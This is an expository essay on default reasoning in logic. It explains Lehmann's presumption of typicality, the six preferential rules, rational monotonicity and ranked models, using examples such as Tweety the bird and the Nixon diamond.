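# The Presumption of Typicality and Rational Monotonicity in Default Reasoning

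## What does it mean to assume that a situation is typical?

Default reasoning draws conclusions from incomplete information by assuming that nothing unusual is going on. The presumption of typicality is the principle that a reasoner should assume the situation is as typical as the information allows. The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann named the principle in 1995 in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*. It belongs to logic and epistemology, and researchers have mostly tried to settle which conclusions it permits.

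The standard example is a bird named Tweety. A reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird, and that birds normally fly, concludes that Tweety flies. When the reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws only that conclusion. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor pointed out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990) that the reasoner remains just as sure that most birds fly, that penguins are birds that do not fly, and that Tweety is a bird.

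"Tweety flies" was a default conclusion, one that a reasoner draws from how things normally are and is ready to withdraw. Mathematical proof is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove conclusions. The AI pioneer John McCarthy explained why in *Circumscription* in 1980. Each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a proof from one set of premises is also a proof from any larger set that includes it. Logicians call default reasoning nonmonotonic because new premises can remove its conclusions.

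Writing the exceptions into a generalisation, as in "Birds fly unless they are penguins, or ostriches, or have a broken wing", would preserve monotonicity but make the generalisation hard to use. In McCarthy's example, a rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other to get someone across a river, and anyone can go on adding conditions after the list has become too long to use. A second difficulty matters more here. Even with a complete list, the reasoner would have to rule out every exception before concluding anything. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot rule out that Tweety is a penguin, and so could not conclude that Tweety flies.

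The first formal systems dealt with this by presuming, in one way or another, that nothing is abnormal. In McCarthy's circumscription, one writes "a bird that is not abnormal flies" and considers only the interpretations of the premises in which as few things as possible are abnormal. If Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies unless something forces Tweety to be abnormal. Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) instead used special rules of inference. One such rule lets us infer "Tweety flies" from "Tweety is a bird", provided that this is consistent with everything else we end up believing. A set of these rules can support two incompatible bodies of conclusions, or no such body at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives examples of both.

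### A notation for defaults

Kraus and colleagues wanted a framework for comparing all these systems, and they built it on the conditional assertion, written a |~ b, which means "If a is all I know, I conclude b by default". For example, bird |~ fly means that a reasoner who knows only that something is a bird concludes that it flies. A knowledge base is the set of conditional assertions that a reasoner holds explicitly. It describes how the world generally behaves, while the facts of a particular case go to the left of the |~ sign. If all we know about Tweety is that it is a penguin, we decide whether to conclude that it flies by checking whether penguin |~ fly follows from the knowledge base.

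The words "all I know" explain how to use the assertion, with all of one's evidence on the left, and are not part of what a describes. Kraus and colleagues warn that if the left-hand side is taken to mean "I know that a", a rule they want to keep will fail. Suppose nobody normally bothers to count the coins in a jar. If I knew that the number of coins was even, I would conclude that someone had counted them, and I would conclude the same if I knew that it was odd. But I already know that the number is even or odd, and I should conclude nothing about counting from that. The problem comes from treating my knowledge of the parity as the premise. If the premise is just the parity, neither of the first two conclusions has any support, so the example no longer breaks the rule.

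It also matters that |~ joins two propositions, because a single operator "normally" combined with the "if" of ordinary logic can't express the same defaults. "Normally, if it is a penguin then it flies" would mean "normally, either it is not a penguin or it flies". This is acceptable as a claim about birds, since birds are normally not penguins, even though we should reject penguin |~ fly. Kraus and colleagues complain that circumscription, in its simple form, translates the two claims into logically equivalent formulas, so the user has to add priorities by hand to distinguish them.

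### The six preferential rules

Kraus and colleagues identified a set of rules for which conditional assertions a reasoner should accept on the basis of others. Lehmann and Magidor restated them in 1992, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, as the following six.

- Reflexivity: a |~ a. Told that it is raining, one concludes that it is raining.
- Left logical equivalence: if a and b are logically equivalent and a |~ c, then b |~ c. Whatever one expects on hearing that Ann and Bob are coming, one expects on hearing that Bob and Ann are coming.
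- Right weakening: if b follows logically from a, and c |~ a, then c |~ b. Someone who expects rain and wind expects rain.
- And: if a |~ b and a |~ c, then a |~ (b and c). Birds normally fly and birds normally have feathers, so birds normally fly and have feathers.
- Or: if a |~ c and b |~ c, then (a or b) |~ c. If the party will normally be great should John come, and also should Cathy come, then it will normally be great if at least one of them does.
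- Cautious monotonicity: if a |~ b and a |~ c, then (a and b) |~ c. Someone who expects rain tonight, and expects the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, still expects Fireball to win on learning that it did rain.

A set of conditional assertions that obeys all six rules is a preferential relation. *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* reports some consensus on these rules, but little on what defaults mean. Yet Reiter's default logic violates the last two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Suppose that Smith is either Amish or a Quaker, and that both groups are normally pacifists. The rule Or allows the conclusion that Smith is a pacifist, but default logic does not.

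Cautious monotonicity is the part of monotonicity that still holds in default reasoning. Under this rule, we keep our earlier conclusions when we learn something we already expected. We don't expect a bird to be a penguin, so the rule allows us to withdraw "Tweety flies" when we learn that Tweety is a penguin, as we should.

The list omits two familiar patterns of argument, transitivity and contraposition. Transitivity is the step from a |~ b and b |~ c to a |~ c. Penguins are a counterexample, since penguins are birds and birds fly, but penguins don't. Kraus and colleagues prove the stronger result that adding transitivity to the basic rules restores monotonicity in full. Since (a and b) |~ a holds by logic, transitivity would let us infer (a and b) |~ c from a |~ c for any b. Adding contraposition, the step from a |~ b to not-b |~ not-a, also restores monotonicity.

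If a knowledge base contains the assertions penguin |~ bird, penguin |~ not-fly, and bird |~ fly, the six rules together let us derive bird |~ not-penguin. Kraus and colleagues state this result and leave the proof, which is short, to the reader.

1. Cautious monotonicity, applied to the two assertions about penguins, gives (penguin and bird) |~ not-fly.
2. By right weakening, (penguin and bird) |~ (not-penguin or not-fly). A bird that is not a penguin satisfies the same disjunction by logic alone, so (bird and not-penguin) |~ (not-penguin or not-fly).
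3. Those two cases cover all birds, so Or gives bird |~ (not-penguin or not-fly).
4. And combines this with bird |~ fly. A bird that flies, and is either not a penguin or does not fly, is not a penguin. Hence bird |~ not-penguin.

Nobody told the reasoner that penguins are unusual birds. It follows from the fact that penguins lack something that birds normally have.

### Situations ordered by typicality

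Preferential models help explain why a reasoner should obey these rules. A preferential model is a collection of situations, with an order that makes some more typical than others. Each proposition in the language is either true or false in each situation. The order is strict (no situation is more typical than itself) and transitive. It is also partial, so two situations may not be comparable. In such a model, a |~ b holds when b is true in all the most typical a-situations, meaning those for which no other a-situation is more typical.

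Here is a small one, with Tweety a bird in each of four situations:

- the ordinary flier, in which Tweety is not a penguin and flies;
- the injured bird, in which Tweety is not a penguin and does not fly;
- the ordinary penguin, in which Tweety is a penguin and does not fly;
- the flying penguin, in which Tweety is a penguin and flies.

Let the ordinary flier be more typical than the other three, and let the ordinary penguin be more typical than the flying penguin. No other pairs are comparable.

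A reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird must consider all four situations. The ordinary flier is the most typical, so bird |~ fly and bird |~ not-penguin both hold. Learning that Tweety is a penguin rules out the ordinary flier and the injured bird. The ordinary penguin is the more typical of the two situations left, so the reasoner now concludes that Tweety does not fly. The reasoner in the story could therefore drop "Tweety flies" and keep every belief about birds in general, because the situation that supported the conclusion was ruled out while the order of typicality stayed the same.

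Suppose instead that the reasoner had learned only that Tweety is a bird that does not fly. The injured bird and the ordinary penguin remain, and neither is more typical than the other. So the reasoner concludes neither that Tweety is a penguin nor that Tweety is not. (In ranked models, a special case, any two situations either compare or tie.)

This ordering explains why the more contentious rules hold. For Or, suppose c is true in all the most typical a-situations and all the most typical b-situations. Any situation that is most typical among those where a or b is true must be most typical among the a-situations if a is true in it, and among the b-situations if b is, so c is true in it either way. For cautious monotonicity, if b is true in all the most typical a-situations, then learning b rules out none of them, and they remain the most typical. This second argument requires a condition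 called smoothness, which says that every a-situation is either most typical itself or has a most typical a-situation below it in the order. Smoothness always holds in a finite model, but it can fail in an infinite one where situations become more and more typical without end.

Kraus and colleagues proved that every preferential model yields a preferential relation and that every preferential relation comes from some preferential model. To prove the second part, they had to let the same assignment of truth values occur at several places in the order. They were mainly interested in the rules and used the models as a tool for studying them, so they did not conclude from this result that the world contains an order of typicality. For Lehmann and Magidor, the order is in the reasoner's mind and reflects which states of the world seem more natural.

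### Typical, frequent, certain

A default conclusion is not certain. In the small model, bird |~ fly holds even though three of the four situations are exceptions or near-exceptions, and the bird stays on the ground in two of them. The conclusion would be certain only if the bird flew in every situation. The notation can also express that a situation is ruled out entirely, by putting a contradiction to the right of |~. Kraus and colleagues give the example "I am the Queen of England", from which most people would be willing to conclude anything because they disregard the possibility altogether.

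The difference between typical and frequent is easier to miss because so many of the examples are about what most birds do. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy listed several uses of default reasoning that don't depend on frequencies. If someone orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, because by convention the builder should assume the bird can fly unless told otherwise. If most of the birds that people ordered cages for were flightless, this convention would be inefficient but not wrong. A group may also have a policy of meeting on Wednesday unless it decides otherwise, which involves no probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on defeasible reasoning, following Asher and Pelletier, similarly holds that the generic sentence "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident had left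 every surviving bird flightless.

Defining a |~ b as "more than half of the a-cases are b-cases" does not satisfy the six rules, because it breaks a rule that follows from them, called Cut: if a |~ b and (a and b) |~ c, then a |~ c. Suppose that nine of twelve vegans are environmentalists, and that six of those nine, but none of the other three, avoid palm oil. Then most vegans are environmentalists, and most vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, but only half of the vegans avoid palm oil. The proportions are those used in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on non-monotonic logic. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that accepting Cut means holding that a default conclusion is as secure as the assumptions behind it, and they grant that someone may well be unwilling to accept that.

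Frequency still matters. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), which treats defaults, typicality and normality as related but different notions, observes that default inferences succeed just to the extent that the default is normal in the statistical sense. That seems right. How often birds fly is a good reason for adopting bird |~ fly and a good test of whether the default was worth adopting, but it is not what the default means.

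### What the six rules leave open

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from a knowledge base by the six rules. Lehmann and Magidor call the resulting set the preferential closure of the knowledge base, and define it as the set of conditional assertions that hold in every preferential model of the knowledge base. It is also the smallest preferential relation that contains the knowledge base.

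The preferential closure is too cautious for anyone who wants to presume that things are typical. If the knowledge base contains only bird |~ fly, most people would conclude that a green bird flies, since nothing in the knowledge base mentions colour. But some preferential models satisfy bird |~ fly because the most typical birds fly and are not green, while the most typical green birds do not fly. So (bird and green) |~ fly is not in the preferential closure, and a reasoner who relies on that closure alone cannot conclude that green birds fly. The same problem arises with other properties that the knowledge base doesn't mention. Kraus and colleagues noticed it in an example of their own, where they thought a default about poor people should carry over to poor people with some further, unmentioned property, but it did not.

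The reasoner in that position assumed that a bird was typical, then stopped assuming it after learning one irrelevant detail. To keep assuming it, the reasoner must accept some conditional assertions that the six rules do not force, but not all of them, because accepting them all would again lead to the conclusion that penguins fly. Lehmann and Magidor doubted that any one choice of assertions would suit every reasoner in every situation. We can still ask which additional conclusions the assumption of typicality justifies and what rule governs them.

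## What does rational monotonicity demand, and why was it adopted?

A reasoner who relies on the six rules alone cannot conclude from bird |~ fly that green birds normally fly, because of preferential models like this one, which has only two situations. In the first, Tweety is a bird that flies and is not green. In the second, Tweety is a green bird that does not fly. The first situation is more typical.

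Lehmann and Magidor found this gap "particularly annoying". They argued that if we know nothing about how being green affects birds, it is sensible to assume that it has no effect and that some normal birds are green. Those birds then have whatever properties normal birds have.

In the two-situation model, no normal bird is green. Someone who orders the situations this way accepts bird |~ not-green, so they have some excuse to reconsider whether Tweety flies when they learn that Tweety is green, as we do when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The six rules also allow a reasoner with no expectation about colour to reconsider, even without that excuse. To see how, add a third situation, the green flier, in which Tweety is a green bird that flies, and make it incomparable with the other two. The most typical birds are now the plain flier and the green flier. Both fly and only one is green,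 so the reasoner concludes that Tweety flies and has no view about Tweety's colour. Learning that Tweety is green rules out the plain flier, which was the only situation more typical than the grounded green bird. Neither of the two remaining situations is more typical than the other, and Tweety flies in only one of them, so the reasoner no longer concludes that Tweety flies.

### The rule

Rational monotonicity forbids this. It requires that if a |~ b holds and a |~ not-c does not, then (a and c) |~ b holds. In other words, a reasoner who concludes b from a, and does not conclude from a that c is false, must still conclude b after also learning c. Lehmann and Magidor call a preferential relation that obeys this rule a rational relation.

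Cautious monotonicity requires a reasoner to keep a conclusion when it learns something it already expected. Rational monotonicity extends this requirement to cases where the reasoner had no expectation either way. Neither rule applies if the reasoner expected the opposite of what it learns. For example, the usual assertions about penguins yield bird |~ not-penguin, so a reasoner who accepts them can obey rational monotonicity without concluding that penguins fly.

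The six rules already guarantee that a preferential reasoner with no expectation about colour can never go from "Tweety flies" to "Tweety does not fly" on learning that Tweety is green. The derivation of bird |~ not-penguin works equally well for any other property, so a reasoner who accepts both bird |~ fly and (bird and green) |~ not-fly must accept bird |~ not-green, which is an expectation about colour. At most, the reasoner ends up with no opinion about whether Tweety flies, as happened with the three situations above. Lehmann and Magidor warn against confusing this weaker guarantee with rational monotonicity, under which the reasoner must go on believing that Tweety flies.

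One premise of rational monotonicity is that the reasoner does *not* accept a |~ not-c. The other six rules have no such premise, so a reasoner using them can start from the assertions it accepts and add more in any order, without ever having to take one back. But an assertion that is absent when we apply rational monotonicity may be added later. Suppose that a knowledge base contains bird |~ fly and (bird and green) |~ sing. The six rules yield neither bird |~ not-green nor (bird and green) |~ fly. Which assertions we then add using rational monotonicity depends on where we begin.

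- If we begin with singing, we note that green birds sing and that we have not concluded that green birds fly. The rule then lets us add that green birds that do not fly sing.
- If we begin with flying, we note that birds fly and that we do not expect them not to be green. The rule then lets us add that green birds fly. But the step about singing relied on the absence of exactly this assertion, so we can no longer take it.

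Kraus and colleagues wrote rational monotonicity entirely in terms of assertions a reasoner does not accept. If a reasoner accepts neither (a and c) |~ b nor a |~ not-c, then it does not accept a |~ b. An equivalent version, often easier to use, is that a reasoner that accepts a |~ b must also accept (a and c) |~ b or a |~ not-c. We can therefore use the rule to test a finished set of assertions, but we can't generate the set by applying it repeatedly.

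### The case for the rule

Kraus and colleagues had considered many other rules that derive assertions from assertions, and saw good reason to think that none belonged with the basic six. But they also thought that many reasoners who obey all six still behave irrationally, so they looked for a different kind of rule. They proposed three, of which rational monotonicity was the strongest. It implies the other two, disjunctive rationality and negation rationality.

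Kraus and colleagues give an example. Suppose we hold that a party will normally be great, but not that it will be great even if Peter comes, because we think he could well spoil it. Rational monotonicity then requires us to hold that Peter will normally stay away. Under this rule, only learning something we expected to be false can force us to give up a conclusion. They value this because it limits how much we have to revise as we learn new things.

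Lehmann and Magidor likewise thought the rule's most attractive feature was that a reasoner need not retract anything when it learns a fact whose negation it could not previously derive. Ken Satoh had called reasoning that obeys the rule "lazy", and they approved of the name.

The party example is persuasive because the attitude in question looks like an oversight. If Peter may well come, and we doubt that the party would survive his coming, we should have had doubts about the party from the start. But the reasoner with the three bird situations has made no such mistake. For this reasoner, the green flier is one of the most typical birds, and Tweety flies in that situation. The doubt arises later, because the reasoner has not decided whether the green flier is more typical than the grounded green bird. The argument about Peter works if a rational reasoner has to make such comparisons, but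 it gives no separate reason to think so. Someone who sees nothing wrong with leaving two situations uncompared can therefore reject the rule.

The rule was also controversial from the start. It resembles an axiom of conditional logic known as CV, to which some philosophers, John Pollock in particular, had objected. Lehmann and Magidor recommended that readers consider these objections but held that they don't apply to default reasoning. Kraus and colleagues similarly explained their disagreement with Matthew Ginsberg, who had proposed using conditional logic for default reasoning. A conditional in that logic is about what would be true if a were true and everything else stayed as close as possible to how it actually is, while a conditional assertion a |~ b makes no reference to how things actually are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes rational monotonicity as more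 controversial than cautious monotonicity.

### Ranked models

If missing comparisons cause the trouble, we can require that the order of typicality have none. Lehmann and Magidor call an order modular if, whenever x is more typical than y, any third situation z is less typical than x or more typical than y. A ranked model is a preferential model with a modular order.

The order of the three bird situations is not modular. The plain flier is more typical than the grounded green bird, but the green flier is neither less typical than the plain flier nor more typical than the grounded green bird.

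A modular order sorts situations into levels. Two situations tie when neither is more typical than the other. In a partial order, z can tie with both x and y, as the green flier does, even though x is more typical than y. Modularity rules this out, so two situations that tie with a third also tie with each other. Tied situations therefore form groups, and any two groups are ordered by typicality. If we give more typical groups lower levels, one situation is more typical than another exactly when its level is lower.

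To turn the three bird situations into a ranked model, we have to rank the green flier against the other two. If the plain flier stays more typical than the grounded green bird, the green flier can go in five possible places. Birds fly by default in all five models, but the models differ in what they imply about colour and about green birds.

| Level of the green flier | Expected colour of a bird | Default conclusion about a green bird |
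|---|---|---|
| Below the plain flier | Green | It flies |
| Same as the plain flier | No expectation | It flies |
| Between the other two | Not green | It flies |
| Same as the grounded green bird | Not green | None |
| Above the grounded green bird | Not green | It does not fly |

In each row, the reasoner either concludes that green birds fly or expects birds not to be green, as rational monotonicity requires.

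Lehmann and Magidor proved that every ranked model obeys the rule. If a |~ b holds in a ranked model and a |~ not-c does not, then (a and c) |~ b also holds.

1. Since a |~ not-c fails, c is true in at least one of the most typical a-situations. Call this situation t. It is on the lowest level that contains any a-situation.
2. Let s be any of the most typical situations in which a and c are both true. Since a and c are also true in t, t cannot be more typical than s. So s is on the same level as t or a lower one.
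3. No a-situation is on a lower level than t, so s is on the same level as t. This makes s one of the most typical a-situations.
4. Since a |~ b holds, b is true in s. We chose s arbitrarily, so b is true in all the most typical situations in which a and c are true. Hence (a and c) |~ b holds.

The second step depends on situations being arranged in levels. In a partial order, t and s might be incomparable, so t would not be more typical than s, but some other a-situation still could be. This happened in the example of the three birds, where t was the green flier, s was the grounded green bird, and the plain flier was more typical than s.

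Conversely, Lehmann and Magidor proved that every rational relation comes from some ranked model, and from a finite one if the language has finitely many basic propositions. According to Kraus and colleagues, the logician David Makinson had conjectured which models would correspond to the rule. *Nonmonotonic inference operations* contains an infinitary version of the theorem.

The finite case shows how rational monotonicity forces situations into levels. A situation here is a complete description of how things might be, and we leave out any that the reasoner rules out entirely. We call x more typical than y if the reasoner, told only that one of the two is the case, concludes that it is not y. Suppose x is more typical than y, and let z be any third situation. A reasoner told only that one of the three is the case concludes, by the rule Or, that it is not y. Rational monotonicity then leaves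 two possibilities for the further information that it is y or z.

- The reasoner still concludes that it is not y. Then z is more typical than y.
- The reasoner had already expected this information to be false, and so had concluded that x is the case. By cautious monotonicity, it would also conclude x if we told it only that x or z is the case. Then x is more typical than z.

One of these must hold, which is the condition for a modular order.

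Together, the two results show that obeying rational monotonicity amounts to reasoning as if one had sorted all situations into levels of typicality. Anyone who thinks a rational reasoner may leave situations uncompared, in a way that affects its conclusions, must therefore reject the rule. A defender of the rule also cannot treat a tie as a mere lack of opinion. If we put the green flier on the same level as the plain flier, we must also count it as more typical than every situation less typical than the plain flier, including the grounded green bird.

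Levels clarify what it means for a situation to be "as typical as the information allows". It must be on the lowest level that the information leaves open. Lehmann and Magidor also showed that rational relations correspond to certain probability models with infinitely small probabilities, which they took as further support for the rule.

### Why the rule does not settle what to conclude

Lehmann and Magidor proposed that the assertions that follow from any knowledge base should form a rational relation. The preferential closure is often not rational. For example, the closure of bird |~ fly alone contains neither (bird and green) |~ fly nor bird |~ not-green, but a rational relation that contains bird |~ fly must contain at least one of them.

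The preferential closure is whatever holds in every preferential model of the knowledge base. Lehmann and Magidor found that accepting whatever holds in every *ranked* model gives exactly the same closure, even though there are fewer ranked models and so more assertions might have held in all of them. In their words, this attempt to strengthen the closure "fails in a spectacular way". For example, the model with only the plain flier and the grounded green bird is ranked, because it has two levels with one situation on each. Green birds do not fly in that model, so considering only ranked models still does not let us conclude that they fly.

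For a finite knowledge base, we can prove the general result with a construction that Lehmann and Magidor used to study how hard the preferential closure is to compute. Suppose a |~ b does not follow from the knowledge base by the six rules.

1. Then the knowledge base has a finite preferential model in which b is false in one of the most typical a-situations. Call this situation s.
2. Delete everything except s and the situations more typical than s. This removes nothing that was more typical than a situation we kept, so the situations that are now most typical for any proposition were already most typical for it before. All the assertions in the knowledge base still hold.
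3. Put the remaining situations in a single line, keeping every comparison that the model already made. The assertions in the knowledge base hold again, for the same reason. The line is a ranked model with one situation on each level.
4. No situation more typical than s was an a-situation, so s is the only a-situation left. Since b is false in s, a |~ b fails in this ranked model.

So any assertion that we can't derive with the six rules does not hold in some ranked model of the knowledge base. If we apply the construction to the model with three birds, taking the grounded green bird as s, we delete the green flier and get back the model with two birds.

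Ranked models obey an extra rule, rational monotonicity, yet yield no extra conclusions. *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* attributes this to the language. A knowledge base lists the assertions that a reasoner accepts, and it cannot record that the reasoner does not accept bird |~ not-green. If it could, green birds would fly in every ranked model of the knowledge base. Without such entries, the non-acceptance that rational monotonicity needs as a premise never holds in all the models at once.

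The same paper contains a more general result, which suggests that choosing a different class of models would not help. Suppose that every model in a class obeys the six rules, and that for any list of mutually exclusive propositions and any strict order of plausibility among them, some model in the class ranks them in that order. Then a finite knowledge base entails, over that class, only what the six rules yield. To get more, we have to pick out a particular model of the knowledge base, as several later systems do.

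Casini and Straccia (2026), in *Reasoning with Conditional Interpretations*, distinguish Horn properties, which require one assertion whenever certain others are present, from properties such as rational monotonicity. If two sets of assertions each obey a Horn property, so does the set of assertions they share, because any premises found in both sets lead to the same conclusion in both. Every knowledge base therefore has a unique smallest extension that obeys any chosen Horn properties.

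Rational monotonicity offers no such guarantee. In one of the ranked models in the table, the green flier ties with the plain flier, and in another it ties with the grounded green bird. Both models yield bird |~ fly, but only the first yields (bird and green) |~ fly, and only the second yields bird |~ not-green. The assertions that the two models share therefore include bird |~ fly but neither of the others, which violates the rule.

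So there may be no smallest rational extension. There is always a largest one, but it is useless because everything follows from everything in it. Lehmann and Magidor showed that some knowledge bases have no rational extension whose additions all apply existing conclusions to narrower cases, as (bird and green) |~ fly does with bird |~ fly. Their example is a knowledge base containing everything that holds in a model with three situations, x, y and z, where x is more typical than y, and z is comparable with neither. A rational extension has to make x more typical than z or z more typical than y.

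- If x is more typical than z, a reasoner who learns that x or z is the case concludes that it is not z. The preferential closure does not yield "not z" from any broader premise.
- If z is more typical than y, a reasoner who learns that y or z is the case concludes z, along with anything that is true only in z. The preferential closure does not yield that from any broader premise either.

Whichever comparison we choose, we add a conclusion that the knowledge base did not already support in a more general form.

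A reasoner who knows only that birds normally fly can obey rational monotonicity in more than one way. It can conclude that green birds normally fly too, or it can conclude that birds are normally not green, although it has no evidence about their colour. Lehmann pointed out that the rule does not settle this choice, because it constrains the finished set of assertions without specifying how to construct it. We need a further principle to exclude the second option.

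## What does Lehmann's presumption of typicality add to rational monotonicity?

Lehmann proposed the presumption of typicality as that further principle, one that "begins where rational monotonicity leaves off". Given bird |~ fly, we should accept (bird and green) |~ fly unless we have a convincing reason to accept bird |~ not-green instead. Lehmann's first example is a knowledge base with only one assertion. If that assertion is bird |~ fly, we have no reason to think that birds are normally not green, so we conclude that green birds fly.

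Lehmann, who prepared this part of the paper with Makinson, also called the principle "a weak presumption of monotonicity". Under this presumption, monotonicity holds by default unless there are reasons to override it.

The original examples contain only letters, such as p |~ x, because Lehmann worried that readers who saw the word "bird" would mistake what they know about birds for logic. Replacing the letters with words makes the examples easier to follow, as long as we reason only from what the knowledge base contains.

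### A rational relation that violates the presumption

A ranked model with two levels proves that the presumption does not follow from rational monotonicity. Tweety either is or isn't a bird, is or isn't green, and does or doesn't fly, which gives eight possible situations. Level 0, the more typical level, contains the situations where Tweety is either not a bird or a bird that flies and is not green. Level 1 contains the rest.

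- Level 0 contains the four situations in which Tweety is not a bird, and the one in which Tweety is a bird that flies and is not green.
- Level 1 contains the green bird that flies, the green bird that does not fly, and the bird that is not green and does not fly.

The only bird on level 0 flies, so bird |~ fly holds. Both green birds are on level 1 and only one of them flies, so (bird and green) |~ fly does not hold. The relation still satisfies rational monotonicity, as the relation from any ranked model does, because it contains bird |~ not-green, which nothing in the knowledge base supports. The model includes all eight situations, so (bird and green) |~ fly doesn't fail because a green bird that flies is missing.

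The same model would be unobjectionable for a knowledge base whose only assertion is bird |~ (fly and not-green). When a knowledge base consists of one assertion a |~ b, Lehmann puts the situations in which a is false or b is true on the lower level and the rest on the upper level, which here gives exactly the model above. The same relation is therefore a good answer for someone who starts from bird |~ (fly and not-green) and a bad answer for someone who starts from bird |~ fly, so no condition on the relation alone could separate the two cases.

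### A guide to construction

Lehmann drew the distinction in similar terms. Rational monotonicity constrains the finished relation, while the presumption is a "rough and partial" guide to constructing one. To test a relation against the presumption, we need to know its assertions, the knowledge base it came from, and the reasons that knowledge base provides. Lehmann warned that the difference is easy to overlook. In the green birds example, both principles concern the same pair of assertions.

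Lehmann therefore listed the presumption among the conditions that "appear to be incapable of a purely formal expression" and that examples have to convey. The principle is hard to express as a formula because it contains the phrase "convincing reason". A formal method can still respect it, and in the same paper Lehmann credits rational closure, a fully formal construction, with handling it well.

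### What counts as a convincing reason?

The clearest reason to accept bird |~ not-penguin is that it can be derived. If it follows from the six rules, the presumption does not support the conclusion that penguins fly. Lehmann applies this test in one example and sets the presumption aside because the preferential closure already contains the relevant expectation.

We cannot turn this into a definition simply by accepting (a and c) |~ b whenever a |~ b is in the knowledge base and the six rules do not yield a |~ not-c. A well-known counterexample is the Nixon diamond, named after the American president Richard Nixon. Its knowledge base contains republican |~ not-pacifist and quaker |~ pacifist. Both assertions hold in a model with just two situations, in which a pacifist Quaker who is not a Republican is more typical than a Republican Quaker who is not a pacifist. The only Republican in this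 model is a Quaker, so the six rules do not yield republican |~ not-quaker. A mirror-image model shows that they do not yield quaker |~ not-republican either. Under the proposed definition, we would therefore conclude both that Republican Quakers are not pacifists and that they are. By the rule And, we would have to rule out Republican Quakers altogether, although Nixon was one.

The rational extensions of the knowledge base share only what the six rules yield, so counting something as a reason when all of them contain it does not help.

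The example of the Republican Quaker is a reason for caution. The six rules imply that, without any information, we should expect a person not to be both a Republican and a Quaker. This doesn't tell us whether a Republican Quaker is unusual among Republicans, Quakers or both. A rational relation must still contain republican |~ not-quaker or quaker |~ not-republican. Rational closure contains both, so it yields no conclusion about whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist, and Lehmann and Magidor thought this was intuitively right. If they were right, we can't judge whether a reason is convincing by looking at one assertion at a time. The presumption that Republican Quakers are not pacifists fails because an equally good presumption supports the opposite.

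Lehmann and Magidor then add the assertion that rich people are normally Republicans, and consider rich Quakers who are not Republicans. Such people are unusual, so rational closure supports no conclusion about whether they are pacifists. Lehmann and Magidor call this outcome "more debatable", and suggest adding an explicit assertion if we want to conclude that they are. Their doubt is understandable, because our reason to think these people atypical concerns wealth and party, and nothing connects it to the pacifism of Quakers.

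What we know but have not written down does not block the presumption of typicality. If the knowledge base contains only bird |~ fly, the presumption supports the conclusion that birds with broken wings fly, and we have to add an assertion about broken wings to prevent it. If we discover that only half of green birds fly, we want no conclusion about whether a green bird flies, but a knowledge base cannot record that we don't accept an assertion. We can instead add bird |~ not-green, which blocks the presumption. This makes us call green birds unusual just to avoid a conclusion about them, but rational monotonicity already requires that of anyone who accepts bird |~ fly but not (bird and green) |~ fly. Anyone who objects to it is therefore objecting to rational monotonicity rather than to the presumption.

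### Independence, priority and specificity

The presumption of typicality no longer helps once we have a convincing reason to think a case atypical. Lehmann therefore adds a stronger one, the presumption of independence, under which we presume that a case atypical in one respect is typical in others.

In Lehmann's second example, the knowledge base contains bird |~ fly and bird |~ not-green. The second default makes green birds atypical, so the presumption of typicality no longer supports the conclusion that they fly. The presumption of independence still supports it, since nothing suggests that colour affects flight.

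The third example has the form of a familiar problem about penguins. Birds normally fly, birds that are penguins normally do not fly, and birds normally have wings. The six rules yield bird |~ not-penguin, so the presumption of typicality does not settle whether penguins have wings. But penguins are unusual because they normally do not fly, and we have no reason to connect that to wings, so we conclude by the presumption of independence that they have wings. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) compares this problem to one about etiquette from the philosopher John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, and you ought to put your napkin on your lap, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. The exception for asparagus overrides the rule about fingers, but you still ought to put your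 napkin on your lap.

If we presume independence, our conclusions can depend on how we write down the same information. Under the six rules, the pair of assertions bird |~ fly and bird |~ not-green is equivalent to the single assertion bird |~ (fly and not-green). Yet Lehmann wants to conclude from the pair that green birds fly, and does not conclude this from the single assertion. Lehmann grants that this dependence is probably a drawback, but argues that it is unavoidable if we read defaults this way.

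The two presumptions can also conflict. In the fourth example, birds normally fly and birds that are penguins normally do not. Nothing suggests that penguins are normally not black, so the presumption of typicality supports the conclusion that black penguins do not fly. The presumption of independence supports both this conclusion and its opposite, since it also extends "birds fly" to black penguins. Lehmann's third principle, priority to typicality, resolves such conflicts in favour of the presumption of typicality, so the conclusion is that black penguins do not fly.

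The fifth example is less obvious. Its form fits a shop with an alarm:

- The power is normally on.
- When the power is on, the alarm is normally silent.
- When there is a break-in, the alarm normally sounds.

Suppose there is a break-in and the power is on. The alarm normally sounds during a break-in, and we have no reason to think that the power is normally off during one, so the presumption of typicality supports the conclusion that the alarm sounds in this case too. The alarm is normally silent when the power is on, but we cannot use the same presumption to carry this over, because the six rules imply that there is normally no break-in when the power is on. With no information, we expect the power to be on and hence the alarm to be silent. Since a break-in would normally set off the alarm, we also expect no break-in. By cautious monotonicity, we still expect no break-in when we add that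 the power is on. Only the presumption of independence supports a silent alarm, and typicality takes priority over independence, so we conclude that the alarm sounds.

The fourth principle, respect for specificity, applies when two presumptions conflict and one starts from an assertion about a more specific case. We should then prefer the conclusion based on that assertion. Lehmann notes that others had generally accepted this principle but that it is hard to formalise, because it is unclear when a conclusion is "based on" one assertion and not another.

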